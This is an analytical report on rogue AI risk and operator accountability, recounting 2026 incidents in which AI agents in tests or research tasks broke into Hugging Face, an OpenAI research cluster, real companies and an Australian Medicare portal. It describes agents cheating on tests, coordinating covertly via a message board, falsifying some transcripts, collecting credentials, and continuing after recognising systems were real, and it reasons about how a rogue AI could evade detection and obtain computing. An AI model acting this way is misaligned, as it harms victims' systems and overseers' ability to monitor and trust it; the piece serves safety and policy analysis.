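How much an operator will spend on monitoring an agent depends on how much of the harm the operator would have to pay for. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and better monitoring would prevent four-fifths of that risk. The monitoring would save the public an average of $400,000 a year. But an operator with only $2 million to lose would save an average of $16,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay $100,000 a year for the monitoring. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers covered the full $50 million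 and charged careful operators less, though not much if everyone, including the insurer, thought the agent was harmless.

A successful operator also puts the same model into many companies. If a misaligned agent works for 1,000 clients and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a slip that could reveal its misalignment, one will slip every ten days on average. The operator can then withdraw all the copies at once, which is much easier than tracing a rogue AI's copies through separate false names. But someone has to recognise the slip as a sign of misalignment. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the operator may assume it was an ordinary mistake, fix the fault and keep selling the agent.

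AI developers are operators too, since they use their own agents for programming and research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made these deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

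### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began in early July, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck on these exercises found a way to leave messages for one another and began looking for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, and from there into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

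OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would disqualify them for cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

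The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives the company's count of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

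OpenAI noticed the attack after the victim, Hugging Face, did. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it connected them to Hugging Face. By then the agents had returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster, a large group of linked computers. They had started with permission to do practice exercises and ended up controlling machines that a rogue AI would have to rent or steal.

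OpenAI already read the chains of thought of most of the agents its staff used for programming, but not those of the agents in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI now knows what this attack looked like, and the next one may look different. The records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

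Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. In late May, some staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

OpenAI had as strong a commercial reason to prevent this as almost any operator could have, so the case is good evidence that an operator's incentives don't guarantee adequate monitoring. Those incentives had a large effect afterwards. OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible and paused some of its training. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30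 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Breaches that the victims missed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and four of those six runs affected the same organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected.

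Three different models were involved:

- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
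- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That description fits the research model fairly well but Mythos 5 less well, because Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, and then persuaded itself on thin evidence that it was in a simulation. Anthropic says the model's behaviour fell short of what the company wants.

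The earliest of these breaches happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The company tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed the breach.

The Australian government didn't notice either when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked this agent to research public spending on medicine, not to take a cybersecurity test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it opened patient records.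 Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the data involved. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

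Among the five organisations, only Hugging Face is known to have caught the agents by itself. Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic reached learned of the breaches because a developer had kept records of its agents' actions and eventually searched those records. A rogue AI running on its own servers would leave no such records with a developer, so its victims would have to notice the intrusion themselves or hear about it from someone else who had.

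The sample is tiny, and it may make victims look less observant than they are, because an attack that ends after a few hours and does little damage is easy to miss. Hugging Face, by contrast, had hundreds of agents on its systems for days.

### Access without independence

The incidents show that AI systems can gain access to other people's computers without being trusted, but not that they could survive on their own. All of these agents were being tested or used by their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which paid for the computing and could end the runs. Activity on the agents' message board fell sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July. No Claude model copied itself out of its test, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare case had set up lasting access.

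The attack on Hugging Face would also have been expensive for an AI that had to pay for its own computing. If each of the 700 agents needed as much computing as the example AI, which spends about $100 a day, three days of work would cost $210,000. OpenAI says the agents most responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning, so the real cost may have been higher. But two of Anthropic's breaches took only a single run each. A rogue AI with a modest budget could probably get into poorly defended systems, but perhaps not better-defended ones.

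The agents' aims are another reason for caution. They wanted to pass a test, so most had no evident use for money or a permanent base. Some did start to collect credentials and access because these might help the group later, which is closer to what a rogue AI would need. Others refused to take part, including one that reasoned the attack was “clearly unethical” and left the message board.

A rogue AI might be more dangerous than these agents in one respect. OpenAI ran its tests without many of the safeguards it gives customers. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about sanctioned customer deployments, but a rogue AI trying to break into computers would have no reason to run itself with those safeguards. OpenAI also expects many other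 models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

### Whether stolen access can replace a job

People who think the accountability barrier limits a rogue AI can reply that a break-in is a poor substitute for a job. Victims change their passwords and fix the flaw that let the AI in. An AI that has lost access to its developer's machines still needs somewhere to run, and it will soon need money and human helpers too.

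The strength of this reply depends on how quickly victims notice. Suppose a rogue AI breaks into one new set of suitable machines each month and runs on them until the owner finds it. If owners take three days on average, it will have somewhere to run only about a tenth of the time. If they take three months, it will usually have about three places at once, and losing one won't stop it. Hugging Face found its intruders within days, but the Medicare breach went unnoticed for twelve weeks, until OpenAI reported it.

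Stolen computing is probably easier to notice than a visit to a statistics portal. The largest model in the earlier examples needed 63 GPUs, which an owner could rent out for about $46,000 a month. If an AI took over that many, the owner would have a good reason to find out what was using them. A smaller model would be easier to hide but probably less capable.

Lack of money is a problem even for an intruder. Mythos 5 once needed an account with an online service, so it looked for a phone number. It tried several ways to get money to pay for one, but all of them failed. It then found a free service that would accept it. The lack of money slowed the model down and might have stopped it if every service had been equally strict.

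An AI that stole as much money as the Arup fraudsters did wouldn't need wages, but it would still need somewhere to keep the money and someone to sell it computing. Banks and computing providers could therefore limit an AI that never applied for a job. They would have less time to act, though, because a thief may need an account for only a day, while a worker needs one every month.

Each break-in also gives a victim reason to investigate, whereas a client who receives good work has no reason to call the police. An AI that wanted to stay hidden for years might therefore prefer ordinary jobs even if it could steal, at least while the jobs paid its server bills. An AI that expected its hiding place to last only a week would have much less reason to be patient. Intruders sometimes need people's trust too. In AISI's test, an agent invented people to win over a software maintainer.

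The reply is therefore convincing about long-term survival, but much less so about a single damaging act. An agent inside a sanctioned deployment already has computing power, so it doesn't have to earn money to pay for it, and it may need only a few hours of access to somebody else's systems to do serious harm.

### Who answers for the harm

After each of these incidents, an identifiable company answered for what its agents had done. Anthropic contacted the organisations it had harmed and is helping the two it reached repair the damage. It says it is approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He promised to notify victims immediately in future and said OpenAI would support a legal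 duty to report breaches.

The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two (Fortune, 2026). The United States has no equivalent law. Such a duty works only if there is a developer that knows what its model did and can be fined for hiding it.

Even when there is a company to blame, it may be unclear what the company owes. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an Australian taskforce will consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law suits AI agents. Some victims may get only an apology and a promise of better monitoring. Still, the Australian government can summon OpenAI's executives, and the company wants to keep doing business in Australia.

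For five days in July, Hugging Face was in much the same position as a rogue AI's victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. It could protect its own systems, but it had nobody to sue or to ask what else the agents had taken. OpenAI came forward on 21 July and had already begun stopping the test runs. If the agents had belonged to nobody, Hugging Face would have had to wait for investigators to find the machines they were running on.
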